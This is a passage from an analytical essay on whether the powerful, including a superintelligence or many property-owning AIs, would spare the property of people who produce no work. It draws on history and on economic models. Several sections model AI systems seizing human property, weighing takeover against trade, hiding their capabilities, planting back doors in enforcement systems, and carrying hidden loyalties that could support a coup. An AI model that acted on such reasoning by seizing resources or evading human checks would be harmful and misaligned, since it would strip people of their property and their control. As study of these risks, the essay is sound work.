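Mass armies also affected the property of the rich. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared tax rates in 20 countries over two centuries and found that countries that put at least 2 percent of their population into uniform for a war taxed the rich much more heavily afterwards than countries that did not. During the First World War and its aftermath, the top income tax rate rose from about 8 to 60 percent in Britain and from 7 to 77 percent in the United States. Extending the vote did not reliably raise taxes on the rich.

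Scheve and Stasavage attribute the increase to the argument that if the state conscripted poor men while the rich stayed at home and profited from war contracts, fairness required it to conscript wealth too. Governments' need for enormous sums might explain much of the increase by itself, but it does not explain why they raised the money so heavily from the rich. Britain had also needed money to fight the Napoleonic Wars, but its income tax then took no more than 10 percent from anyone.

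Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argued in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) that railways made huge armies practical and precision weapons later made them less useful. The United States ended conscription in 1973. Its top income tax rate fell from 91 percent in the early 1960s to 28 percent in 1988, though competition for mobile capital and changing economic ideas also contributed. Rich owners may therefore have gained when the state stopped needing mass armies.

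When established democracies ended conscription, poorer citizens lost an argument for taxing the rich, but none of those democracies took away their vote. This is some of the best evidence that rights can outlast the need that helped create them. The evidence is limited, however, because those governments still depended on the same citizens as workers and taxpayers.

### Norway, the Gulf and the British aristocracy

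Norway stayed democratic after discovering large oil reserves in 1969. Voters already controlled the government, and the country was fairly rich. In Ross's model, an oil field producing $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the country is as poor as Chad, but by only 0.16 if it is as rich as Malaysia. Norway also put most of its oil income into a national fund and continued to tax its citizens heavily. Its experience shows that oil need not undermine democracy, but its government never stopped needing taxpayers.

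Kuwait's rulers became independent of the merchants who had once forced Mubarak to back down. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. But the merchants kept their property. In Crystal's account, they gave up most of their claim to political power, and the rulers left business to them and gave them a share of the oil wealth through contracts. This is a serious counterexample to the idea that people lose their property once a ruler can do without their money. However, there were few merchants, and the rulers could easily afford to keep them satisfied with oil money.

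Other citizens of the Gulf states also receive public jobs, subsidies and housing, though they have little political power. In January 2011, days after protesters drove out Tunisia's president, Kuwait announced a grant of about $3,500 for every citizen and more than a year of free basic food. The government said it was marking national anniversaries. In the following weeks, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending. The timing suggests that both governments still feared what their citizens might do, as elites do in Acemoglu and Robinson's model when a revolution threatens.

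The foreigners who do most of the work in Kuwait and Qatar receive no such share, and they are far less protected than citizens, who contribute much less labor. For decades, most of them could not change jobs without their employer's permission. Employers need them badly, but a worker whose right to stay depends on one employer has few alternatives, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, having few alternatives makes a worker more attractive to coerce.

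British aristocrats lost control of the government over about a century but kept much of their land. In the 1870s a few thousand families owned most of the country. Guy Shrubsole estimated in *Who Owns England?* (2019) that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30 percent of England. Governments had raised the top rate of tax on estates at death from 8 percent in 1894 to 80 percent in 1949, and many families sold their land. The tax came to about £19 million when the second Duke of Westminster died in 1953, but his family remained among the richest in Britain.

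The aristocrats' experience shows that a class can lose power and still keep some of its property. It is weaker evidence about owners with no power, because these families lost their power slowly. The House of Lords could veto most laws until 1911, and many peers invested in businesses or served in government long afterwards.

### The people these rulers still needed

The powerful in all these cases still relied on other people. Highland landlords needed shepherds to look after the sheep and constables to carry out evictions. Kuwait's ruling family had oil money and few taxpayers, but after Iraq invaded in 1990 it needed foreign armies to recover the country. In exile it also sought the support of Kuwaiti opposition leaders and promised to restore the parliament it had suspended in 1986. Elections followed in 1992.

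The rulers in these cases came to depend on fewer people, or on different ones, but they still depended on someone. Even a rentier state can lose its income if the workers who produce it refuse to cooperate. The cases are therefore not evidence of how a ruler who depended on nobody would behave.

Iran under the shah was a rentier state with one of the largest armies in the region. In the autumn of 1978 its oil workers went on strike and cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to well under 2 million. Conscripts deserted in growing numbers, and the shah left the country in January 1979. The army's commanders declared themselves neutral the following month, and the shah's government fell the same day.

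## Whether self-interest would still protect people who produce nothing

A ruler whose oil wells, offices and weapons worked without people would have nothing to fear from the strikes and desertions that brought down the shah of Iran. No such ruler has ever existed, but theory gives some guidance, because the mechanisms that have restrained rulers often depend on human labor, taxes or cooperation.

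### How much the powerful still need people

American workers still receive about half of the country's income, but their share is the lowest on record. Labor's share of output in businesses outside farming was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). By a different measure, from the Commerce Department, pay and benefits make up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

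At the average pace since 2000, labor's share of business output would take about 130 years to reach zero. FRED's official *Nonfarm Business Sector* series (2026) shows a faster fall of 1.6 percent over the past year, and at that pace it would take about 60 years. Neither figure is a forecast, since automation could speed up or stall. AI explains only part of the decline so far, and GDN Online attributes most of it to weaker unions and manufacturers moving jobs abroad. American employers still wanted many workers in September 2026, when they had about 7.5 million job openings.

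Governments need people's money too. In 2022, corporate taxes made up only 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give this figure in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays about what happens when powerful organizations can replace workers with AI. They compare it with oil's share of government revenue, which is about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They argue that if taxes on AI companies approached those shares of revenue, governments would have much less reason to invest in their citizens.

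### A superintelligence that wants zinc

Thompson (2026) concludes in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that a ruler stronger than any government might still treat people fairly well. The paper applies Olson's theory and similar theories to a computer system far more capable than any person. The system gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. Thompson removes people's protections one at a time.

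At first, people can punish theft by fining the system, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. If the system believes the threat, it prefers buying zinc to stealing it. People also lose something by punishing the system, so they will do it only if they would lose more by leaving the theft unpunished.

Next, Thompson supposes that the system is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory, so the system may limit what it takes to keep them from leaving. If they have nowhere to go, it may still limit what it takes because people who lose everything stop producing, as in Olson's account of the stationary bandit.

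The same condition applies in both cases. Let *S* be what the system gains this year by taking everything, *s* what it gains in each later year after doing so, and *T* what it gains every year by taking a limited share. With a discount factor of *d*, it holds back if

*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right side is the extra gain this year from taking everything, and the left side is the discounted value of the output that doing so destroys.

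Finally, Thompson considers a system that has only one chance to take from people and so disregards what they produce later. People can respond by producing just enough to live on until the system pays them in advance for more. Thompson adapts this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. If the system gains *E* from trading and *I* from ignoring people, it pays in advance when its discount factor over the waiting period is at least *I*/*E*. If trade is worth 10 and ignoring people is worth 8, the threshold is 0.8.

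Thompson concludes that people lose everything only if punishment, exit and patience all fail at once. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers have proposed building AI systems that care only about the short term, since these might be less inclined to seek power. Thompson warns that this could make a powerful system act like a roving bandit.

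### Property that runs itself

Thompson assumes that *T* is larger than *s*, so the system collects more each year by taxing people than it would after taking everything. This is reasonable if owners have to work their property, but wrong if the property can run without them.

The table uses invented numbers, not Thompson's, to show the difference. The ruler's discount factor is 0.95, and a tax brings in 10 a year in both cases.

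| | Owners must work their assets | The assets run themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from seizure this year | 120 | 20 |
| Gain in each later year | 0 | 20 |
| Total value of seizure | 120 | 400 |
| Total value of the tax | 200 | 200 |

In the first case, the ruler gains more by taxing than by seizing. Thompson's condition holds because 0.95 × 120 is 114, and the extra gain from seizure this year is only 110. In the second case, *S* and *s* are equal, so seizure destroys no output and the left side of the condition is zero. The right side is 10, so the condition fails at any discount factor.

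In the second case, greater patience makes seizure more attractive. At a discount factor of 0.99, seizure is worth 2,000 and the tax 1,000, so the ruler's gain from seizing rises from 200 to 1,000. A superintelligence with an unlimited lifespan might therefore be a safer ruler for people who work but a more dangerous one for people who live off income from their property.

Owners can also lose protection before they become entirely unnecessary. Suppose that in the first case the ruler could seize 120 now and still get some income from the land and machines without their owners. He would do better to seize once this income exceeded about 4.2 a year. Even an almost perfectly patient ruler would seize if it exceeded the 10 he collected in tax.

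Thompson suggests that a powerful system might bind itself to a fixed tax to encourage people to produce more. He also thinks that a system that enslaved people would give them food, health care and education if this let it extract more from them. Both arguments depend on output rising when people are treated better. A ruler gains nothing this way from owners who supply no labor, force or cooperation that he needs.

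Being able to leave for a rival ruler's territory protects idle owners less than it protects workers. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, pointed out that people can always sell their labor and nobody can seize it from them. A worker who has been robbed can still offer a rival ruler future work, while a robbed idle owner has nothing left to offer. Leaving therefore helps idle owners only if they move their property in time, which is much easier with a bank balance than with farmland or a data center.

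Idle owners have no future output to withhold, so they cannot insist on payment in advance. In Thompson's model, when trade breaks down, the system ignores people because they have almost nothing worth stealing. The owner of a valuable self-running factory lacks even that protection, and may be less safe than a subsistence farmer on poor land.

Thompson briefly considers a system that needs nothing from people. He argues that it would have little reason to steal, and that if it harmed people, for instance through pollution, they might pay it to stop. But a system that wants nothing people own will not accept payment, and one that does want something of theirs, such as land or energy, can take it. Payment would work only if people controlled something the system valued but could not seize, and labor was the best example.

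### Would human work keep some value?

Thompson answers this problem in a footnote. He argues that a superintelligence might be better than people at making zinc but would have better uses for its time, such as designing tiny machines or solving engineering problems in space. People would have a comparative advantage in zinc, meaning they would give up less by making it. The system would therefore leave the work to them and tax what they made.

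Suppose an hour of the system's computing time can produce either zinc worth 100 or engineering worth 1,000. It loses 900 for every hour it spends on zinc, so it gains by leaving zinc to people, even if they are very slow. But this assumes computing time is scarce. If the system can cheaply build another machine to make zinc, it does not have to interrupt its engineering. Hadshar expects AI workers to be easy to copy, although a shortage of computing power could slow the copying.

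A worker's living costs create a further problem. Suppose a person produces 5 a year and needs 3 to live, which leaves at most 2 for the ruler. If machines could use the same land and energy to produce 8 after their own costs, the ruler would lose at least 6 a year by leaving the person there. The person would still have a comparative advantage in some task, but the output would be worth less than what machines could produce with the same land and energy. Highland landlords made a similar calculation when they replaced tenants with sheep.

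Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that replacing people could become more energy-efficient even in tasks where they have a comparative advantage. He also expects people to learn fewer skills if they think AI will soon make those skills useless, which would make this happen sooner. He presents this as a worst case and acknowledges that much better outcomes are possible.

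Some human work may last because customers want a person to do it. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, for example. Drago and Laine accept this but reply that someone still has to pay for the school. A government that collects nothing from educated workers has no financial reason to pay, and parents without jobs may not be able to.

Comparative advantage may well protect people for a long time while machines are expensive or computing power is scarce. But it is a weak reason to expect permanent protection, because it guarantees only that people's work will be worth something, which may be less than the resources they use are worth.

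### Lenders and taxpayers

Owners who don't work can still lend their savings, which gives a ruler who needs to borrow a reason to protect them. The English crown treated its lenders better after 1688 partly because it needed to borrow again.

Suppose a government owes 100 and has a discount factor of 0.95. If default would shut it out of future borrowing, it gains by repaying only if access to new loans is worth at least about 5.3 a year. A government whose AI revenue covered even wars and other emergencies would value that access at much less, so it would lose little by defaulting.

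At first, AI may make lenders more important, because data centers and power plants are expensive. Carvalho mentions Stargate, a joint venture announced in January 2025 that planned to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States. Companies and governments that need this much money have a strong reason to reassure savers. That reason disappears if automated industries eventually earn enough to pay for their own expansion.

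AI companies could also gain some control over public money. Carvalho expects income tax revenue to fall just as more people need welfare payments. The government would then have to make a deal with these companies to tax them more, which would give them influence over what it spends. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, argues that the growing concentration of capital has already given technology companies a stronger interest in shaping regulation.

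AI companies would then be in much the same position as Parliament under William III. Parliament mainly protected the property of the people it represented, so property owners outside the AI industry might gain little from a government that has to bargain with AI companies.

Even the AI companies' power would depend on the government needing their taxes, and taxing the rich could become difficult. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and spends the income on food and household staff, and the government taxes these transactions. If the family converts the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house, there is no sale for the government to tax. Carvalho thinks such owners might become strong enough to expropriate other people themselves, in which case a weak government would endanger idle owners too.

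### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

A ruler who no longer needs money still needs people to carry out his orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this need has kept even dictatorships partly responsive to the population. If a government badly mistreats the people from whom it recruits its police and soldiers, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order.

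Automation would weaken both checks, and governments have reasons to automate. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if governments can control them, do not take bribes, build their own followings or disobey out of conviction. Hadshar notes that anyone who wants to stage a coup or run a company the size of Amazon currently needs many people to cooperate, which makes it hard to do things that most people find abhorrent.

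Ordinary citizens would lose influence in a similar way. Suppose a ruler would gain 20 from a seizure and lose 60 in a general strike. By the earlier formula for joint resistance, a one-in-four chance of a strike is enough to deter him. If automation reduces that loss to 5, the chance has to be four in five.

People would also find it harder to organize resistance. Weingast's public rules work only if people can understand them, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could write and interpret laws too complex for people to follow without AI. Governments can use AI to break up resistance before it spreads. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

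AI could also help citizens. Hadshar thinks it might let large numbers of people coordinate much faster, which could make the majority more powerful than ever. But she warns that people planning a coup could use the same tools. Better coordination is also of limited use to people who have little to withhold from the ruler.

The strongest reply is that armies and courts will probably employ people for a long time. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) considers drones unlikely to replace all military personnel in the near term. Even a highly automated army would need engineers and commanders, and some of them might refuse to help rob their neighbors. But a ruler who needs only a few people can pay each of them very well. They would resemble the captains in Myerson's model, whose bargain with the ruler excluded everyone else.

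AI systems might refuse some orders. Hadshar discusses the possibility of a company secretly designing its systems to shut down if a government tried to use them to seize power. The same kind of hidden loyalty could help a company stage its own coup, so she is interested in audits that would detect it. Such audits would protect people from the company but remove one possible check on the government.

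### Revolt, drones and votes

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites shared power because the poor might otherwise revolt. Carvalho, who accepts this account, argues that unrest frightened elites because it threatened their personal safety and stopped production. Surveillance and automated weapons could reduce the threat to their safety, and machines that needed no workers would remove the threat to production.

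Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy. He notes that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. He gives more weight to economic development and to rulers' need for mass armies and educated workers. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat of revolt, because strikes and desertions can bring down a government without a battle, as they did in Iran.

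If von Knebel is right about the past, losing the ability to revolt would matter less than Carvalho thinks. But automation would also reduce the need for soldiers and educated workers. Von Knebel points out that AI companies still compete fiercely for talented engineers, but this gives governments a reason to educate a small number of people very well, not everyone.

The effect of drones is uncertain. Von Knebel cites a prediction that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within about two decades. Such weapons, if cheap, could make it dangerous to mistreat even people who produce nothing. Drago and Laine expect drones to do the opposite by enabling governments to defeat any uprising. The outcome depends largely on whether drones are easier to build than to defend against. If drones did help rebels, they would also help criminals and terrorists, and property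 owners might need more protection from their neighbors.

The threat of revolt has helped people whose work a ruler did not need. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea were still 109 per thousand. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine do not expect that threat to protect people for long, because a ruler can withdraw the benefits once he has the means to suppress a revolt.

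The right to vote could last longer, because citizens don't have to produce anything to vote. Hadshar does not expect the United States to take votes away, but she fears that elections will stop deciding much. Parties might use biased AI systems to choose candidates who suit the technology companies. The candidates would compete by promising bigger payments to citizens without jobs, while a few powerful people decided foreign policy and investment.

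Even if votes kept their full power, they would protect only some property. If assets could not move, voters in Acemoglu and Robinson's model would divide everything equally. An idle person with average wealth would lose nothing, but an idle billionaire would lose almost everything.

### Competition between states

Rival states have sometimes protected people from their own rulers. Hadshar points out that foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, and that the Soviet Union collapsed after decades of visible competition with richer countries. A government that impoverishes its people usually becomes weaker than rivals that don't.

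But this gives governments a reason to treat people well only if those people make the country stronger. Kulveit and colleagues expect that once AI does most of the work, competition will push states to rely on it in government and in their armies, since states that keep people in these jobs may fall behind. Drago and Laine add that a state might fall behind if it taxed AI companies to support its citizens.

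This disadvantage might be small at first. Suppose two states start with equal economies, and one reinvests its whole surplus and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other spends a tenth of its surplus on idle people and grows by 9 percent. The second state's economy would be about 9 percent smaller than its rival's after ten years and 37 percent smaller after fifty. A generous state could survive for decades, especially if it had nuclear weapons or strong allies, but each year it would have a stronger reason to cut these payments.

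Competition could also end. Hadshar worries about a single dominant power with no rivals left to defeat or outperform it. A few powers might instead remain and use AI systems to enforce a permanent division of the world's resources. Either outcome would remove the exit option in Thompson's model.

### Would gradual change protect people?

A slow transition should give people time to protect themselves while they still have jobs and votes. Their rights might then outlast the need for their work, just as voting rights remained after conscription ended. People could also acquire shares in automated industries during this time.

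Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why self-interest might not protect people who produce nothing. A company that replaces a worker saves money, and a government that automates an office improves its service, so each step looks sensible by itself. People may even grow richer as they lose influence. In one simplified scenario that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so workers would have little financial reason to resist until they had already lost most of their bargaining power.

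The most obvious remedy is for the government to tax AI companies and support people who have lost their jobs, but this makes citizens more dependent on a government that needs them less. Even if the payments are generous, the people who receive them can't threaten to withhold anything in return.

Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly from incentives and do not estimate how likely their scenario is. Their main historical comparison is with states that depend on oil revenue, where the evidence is mixed. They do show why slow change would not be enough by itself to protect people, who would have to use the time to secure some form of power that did not depend on their work.

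Most of the mechanisms that have restrained the powerful depend on something that owners who produce nothing may be unable to provide. Legitimacy is the main exception, because it depends on what the powerful and their helpers believe.

| Mechanism | What it requires | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Control over force, electricity or something else the powerful need | Theft goes unpunished |
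| A ruler's interest in future taxes | Output that falls when the ruler takes more | A patient ruler gains even more from seizure |
| Exit | Labor or movable property that a rival wants | The ruler loses nothing by driving owners away |
| Trade on credit | Future output that people can withhold | The powerful have no reason to pay in advance |
| Lenders and parliaments | A government that needs their money | Default and rule without consent cost little |
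| Coordinated resistance | Cooperation that the ruler would miss | Even certain resistance does not deter him |
| Revolt and the vote | The ability to threaten elites, or officials who carry out voters' decisions | Elites can withdraw concessions or ignore elections |
| Bargains among elites | The ability to make a fight costly | The stronger side can take everything |
| Paid protection | Profits to share with someone the ruler fears | Nobody has a reason to defend the owner |
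| Convention | Owners who can hurt an intruder | The stronger side gains by ignoring the rule |
| Legitimacy | Powerful people or helpers who consider the owner's claim rightful | Only self-interest can restrain the ruler |

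## Whether the powerful would spare idle owners to protect their own property

The superintelligence in Thompson's model held back because people could harm it or produce things for it. Idle owners can do neither, but the powerful might still spare them if robbing them endangered everyone else's property. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems would spare idle owners for this reason if the systems owned property themselves. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.

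### Fear of being next

Assadi imagines an economy in which many different AIs do the work and keep what they earn. They invest and trade with one another, so each needs to trust that the others will not take its holdings. If some of them robbed people, every other AI would wonder whether it might be next. Even an AI that felt safe would suffer, because its suppliers would work and invest less. AIs that foresaw this would leave human property alone, even if people did no work and the AIs felt no affection for them. This argument covers even helpless owners, whereas the convention "fight if owner, yield if not" restrained only intruders whom the owner could hurt.

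AIs cannot own property today. Assadi would give that right to future systems with lasting goals of their own, because an AI without property would have nothing to lose by rebelling.

Assadi illustrates the argument with Alaska, whose property he values at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states have enough votes to amend the Constitution and take that property, and they would easily win a war. He accepts that they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that no American's property would be secure afterwards.

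In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan objects that Alaskans would fight back and that other Americans are in a similar position to them. An AI that does valuable work may see little resemblance between itself and a person who does none. Alaskans also work, so robbing them would destroy output that the other states want.

The same problem weakens Assadi's main historical example. Under War Communism, from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalized Russian industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and tried to eliminate private trade. Assadi says industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. A civil war caused part of this collapse. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took crops from the people who grew them, so the harvest game already explains why peasants would plant less.

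The land reforms in South Korea and Taiwan around 1950 are a closer test, because many of the landlords only collected rent. Both governments paid them less than the market value of their land. Tenants kept farming, and industrialists in both countries invested heavily in the following decades. The industrialists seem not to have concluded from the reforms that the government would take their factories too.

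### How much fear it takes

Suppose the powerful hold 900 and idle owners hold 100. These numbers are invented. By seizing the 100, the powerful set a precedent that adds a probability *p* to their chance of losing their own 900. On average they gain if

100 > 900*p*,

and so if the added chance is below about 11 percent. The threshold falls quickly when idle owners hold less.

| Idle owners hold | The powerful hold | Seizure pays if the added risk is below |
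|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 100% |
| 100 | 900 | 11% |
| 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 1 | 999 | 0.1% |

Idle owners therefore seem safest when they own a tiny share of the total. Assadi expects people to end up in that position, because AIs will earn higher wages and invest them. But a smaller seizure may also cause less alarm. If taking 100 adds an 11 percent risk and taking 1 adds only a 0.11 percent risk, the powerful roughly break even in both cases, and idle owners are no safer for owning less.

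The example also treats the powerful as a single decision-maker. Suppose instead that 100 AIs hold 9 each and one of them can seize 1 more. That AI gains if the seizure raises its risk of losing its holdings by less than 11 percentage points, even if the other 99 face the same added risk. The group as a whole gains only if the added risk is below about 0.1 percentage points. Like one of Olson's lobbies, an AI with a small stake bears little of the damage it does.

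Filan worries that each AI might have, say, a 0.5 percent chance of seizing something, and that the first seizure would give the others less reason to hold back. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one seizes something is about 63 percent. Assadi replies that AIs might police one another to protect the system. They would then face the problem in Weingast's game, where a group defends a victim when doing so hurts it only if it expects to need the same protection later.

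An AI may not need that protection for a long time. If the danger to its own holdings will arise only in 30 years and its discount factor is 0.95, a loss at that point counts for about a fifth of the same loss today. The powerful in the first row with 900 would therefore seize the 100 unless the added risk exceeded about 52 percent. At a discount factor of 0.99, a risk of about 15 percent would deter them. Greater patience increases both the appeal of seizing property that runs itself and the concern about setting a dangerous precedent.

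### Useful and useless owners

Filan's main reply is that AIs could limit their seizures to those who do nothing useful. An AI with a job would know it was not a target, so the seizures might add almost nothing to its own risk of losing property. Rulers have made such distinctions before. Mexican manufacturers kept investing under selective property rights, although many other people's property was insecure.

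Assadi answers that AIs would not expect to stay safe from a rule that only the useful may own property. He imagines three grades of AI, all more capable than people. The weakest AIs do useful work at first, but newer systems eventually replace them while they still own what they saved. They are then in the same position as people, and the rule would deny them their property too.

This answer assumes that AI keeps improving and that owners cannot simply upgrade old systems. Filan therefore considers a group of AIs that will never become obsolete. They do 60 percent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 percent, and people do none. Assadi thinks that if the strongest AIs robbed people, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher pay. Filan suggests that the strongest could destroy the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the computers the weaker AIs had used. Assadi replies that the weaker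 AIs could threaten to wreck those computers first, and that small, cheap models may always be best for simple, repetitive work.

If Assadi is right, the weaker AIs have real bargaining power, but they could use it to protect only themselves. They might demand a rule that nobody may rob a retired AI, which would do nothing for people. Seizing property from people because they are human would set a less frightening precedent for AIs than seizing it from owners because they are idle, since an AI can become idle but not human.

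Assadi recognizes that AIs might settle on property rights for AIs alone. He thinks this is unlikely if people and AIs already work in the same organizations, because conflicts would then tend to be between groups that include both. He also argues that denying AIs rights would make the division between humans and AIs more obvious. Both points are reasonable, but they depend on arrangements that could change once AIs do all the work.

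Retired people are a more hopeful comparison. Workers pay taxes that support retired strangers, and most pay because evading the taxes or emigrating would leave them worse off. But workers expect to grow old themselves, and retired people can vote. Assadi suggests that AIs might also want to retire, though he does not rely on this. Filan points out that a company building an AI to work would prefer one without that wish.

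The fear of a precedent may be stronger if the powerful are people. The owner of an automated factory does no more work than a pensioner who owns one share in it, so a rule against idle owners would threaten both. To take the pensioner's share and keep the factory, its owner would need a rule based on something else, such as the size of a holding or control of the army.

### When Assadi expects the argument to fail

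Assadi accepts that a single AI able to do everything by itself would have no reason to spare anyone, because there would be no other AI to learn from the precedent or refuse to trade. Such an AI could emerge if AI research became automated and one system improved itself very quickly without needing more chips or outside data. He puts the chance of this "intelligence explosion" at 5 to 10 percent.

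The argument also fails if AIs can coordinate almost perfectly, because they could agree to rob people and no one else. Assadi doubts they will be able to coordinate that well. Each AI would have reasons to hide what it can do, and could not easily bind its future self. Sharing their code might not help much, because neural networks are hard to inspect. They could jointly build another AI to enforce an agreement, but one party might hide a back door in it.

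People's safety also depends on some coordination among AIs, which have to work together to punish a thief. Assadi's argument holds only if AIs coordinate well enough to protect property in general, but not well enough to agree on a victim they can rob without endangering their own property. AIs may pass through such a stage, but nothing guarantees that they will stay in it.

Assadi does not think a large difference in ability is a problem in itself. Amazon has far more sophisticated ways of organizing people than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it does not take his ice cream. The man is safe partly because he and Amazon belong to the same legal system. Assadi expects much more danger if a powerful society of AIs develops separately and then suddenly encounters human society.

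He puts the risk of human extinction or something similar at roughly 5 to 10 percent even if AIs receive property rights, and at perhaps twice that if they do not. These are personal guesses, and they do not measure the chance that people survive but lose much of their property.

### Cherokee land and Tasmania

Assadi's account of the United States' treatment of Native Americans is a test of where fear spreads after a seizure. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to adopt modern farming so that they would need only a small part of their land, perhaps a tenth, and would trade away the rest under some pressure. The Cherokees adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson abandoned the United States' earlier agreements with them. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokees to move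 west, and thousands died.

Assadi thinks this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes learned not to trust the government's promises and later wars became more costly. His argument predicts this kind of fear, but it spread among other Native Americans, who had good reason to think they would be next. White landowners had much less reason to worry. Georgia gave Cherokee land to its own citizens by lottery, and the winners were willing to rely on titles from the state that had just ignored the Cherokees' claims.

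Whether people kept their property did not depend on their usefulness either, since the Cherokees were productive farmers. Filan also points out that Jefferson's plan involved a good deal of expropriation, and Assadi agrees that it was economically rational, though he does not call it just. Fear of setting a precedent may therefore stop the powerful from taking everything, but not from taking most of it.

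Tasmania is Assadi's clearest case of a total expropriation that was rational for those who carried it out. When British settlers arrived in the early nineteenth century, the islanders had been isolated for about 10,000 years. Assadi says they had very limited technology and no government the settlers could negotiate with. The settlers killed many of the islanders, and the colonial authorities moved most of the survivors to a smaller island. The settlers' own property remained secure under British law.

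Assadi attributes the outcome to the enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared property system. People would be in a better position than the Tasmanians were if AIs joined the human economy gradually. But a shared legal system has not always protected owners. German Jews had lived under the same property law as their neighbors for generations when the Nazi government forced them out of their businesses. Many other Germans bought those businesses cheaply instead of treating the seizures as a threat to their own property.

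Assadi mentions Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who supported Hitler at first but turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Russian businessmen who stayed loyal after the seizure of Yukos also found that they could become targets. These cases support Assadi's claim that robbing one group can endanger others, but they give less support to his claim that the others will foresee the danger in time to prevent the first robbery.

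### Trade as a reason for peace

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to be able to own property, make contracts and sue, because AIs could then gain more by trading with people than by robbing them. Salib and Goldstein point out that AI systems currently belong to the companies that make them, so an AI would have no secure claim to anything it earned.

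In the model, people and AIs get 1,000 each if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than 5,000, the most it could have gained by attacking.

This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but no number is enough if AIs are too impatient. Even if trade never ends, the discount factor from one trade to the next must be at least 0.9994. An AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 would need to expect about 86 such trades a year.

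People would also need something they could keep selling, since they can sell land and machines only once. Salib and Goldstein accept that when people have nothing left to offer, AIs again do best by seizing what they can. Lasting peace in their model therefore requires human work to keep some value. They argue that comparative advantage could preserve that value if AIs are short of chips, but not if AIs are short of energy, which people also need to survive.

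Assadi's argument does not depend on demand for human work, so concern about precedent could still protect people after trade no longer did. But trade gives an AI a direct reason to leave its customers and suppliers alone, while a precedent for taking people's property matters only if other AIs see it as a threat to themselves.

Salib and Goldstein also mention an automatic system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs if they seized power. In the earlier example, a system that destroyed 60 of the idle owners' 100 would leave the powerful only 40 to gain, which would lower the threshold from 11 to about 4 percent. Such a system would let idle owners punish a seizure, but it would be dangerous if it went off by mistake.

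### Losing property without a seizure

The powerful can also reduce idle owners' holdings by taxing them, issuing new shares and changing the law. Every owner already expects some of these measures, so they need not cause the alarm that Assadi's argument depends on.

Suppose the government taxes all property at 10 percent and spends the money on research that benefits only the powerful. In the original example, the powerful pay 90 and idle owners pay 10, but the powerful receive benefits worth 100. Everyone has paid the same rate, yet idle owners have lost a tenth of their property to the powerful. A similar tax of 2 percent a year would take nearly two thirds of idle owners' holdings over 50 years if those holdings earned no return. There may be no clear point at which other owners would agree that the tax had become expropriation.

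A company's managers can do something similar by issuing themselves cheap shares. Suppose a company is worth 1,000 and has 1,000 shares, of which idle owners hold 100. If the managers buy 1,000 new shares for a total of 200, the company is worth 1,200 but has 2,000 shares. The idle owners still hold 100 shares, but the value of those shares falls from 100 to 60. Other shareholders lose too, so they have a reason to demand rules against this, but those rules will help idle owners only if somebody enforces them on the idle owners' behalf.

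Britain's history shows that a legal system can take customary rights from weak people without frightening investors. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Parliament passed thousands of acts that enclosed open fields and common land. Many villagers lost the use of land where they had grazed animals or gathered fuel, often without adequate compensation. Investors still trusted British property law, as they did during the Highland Clearances.

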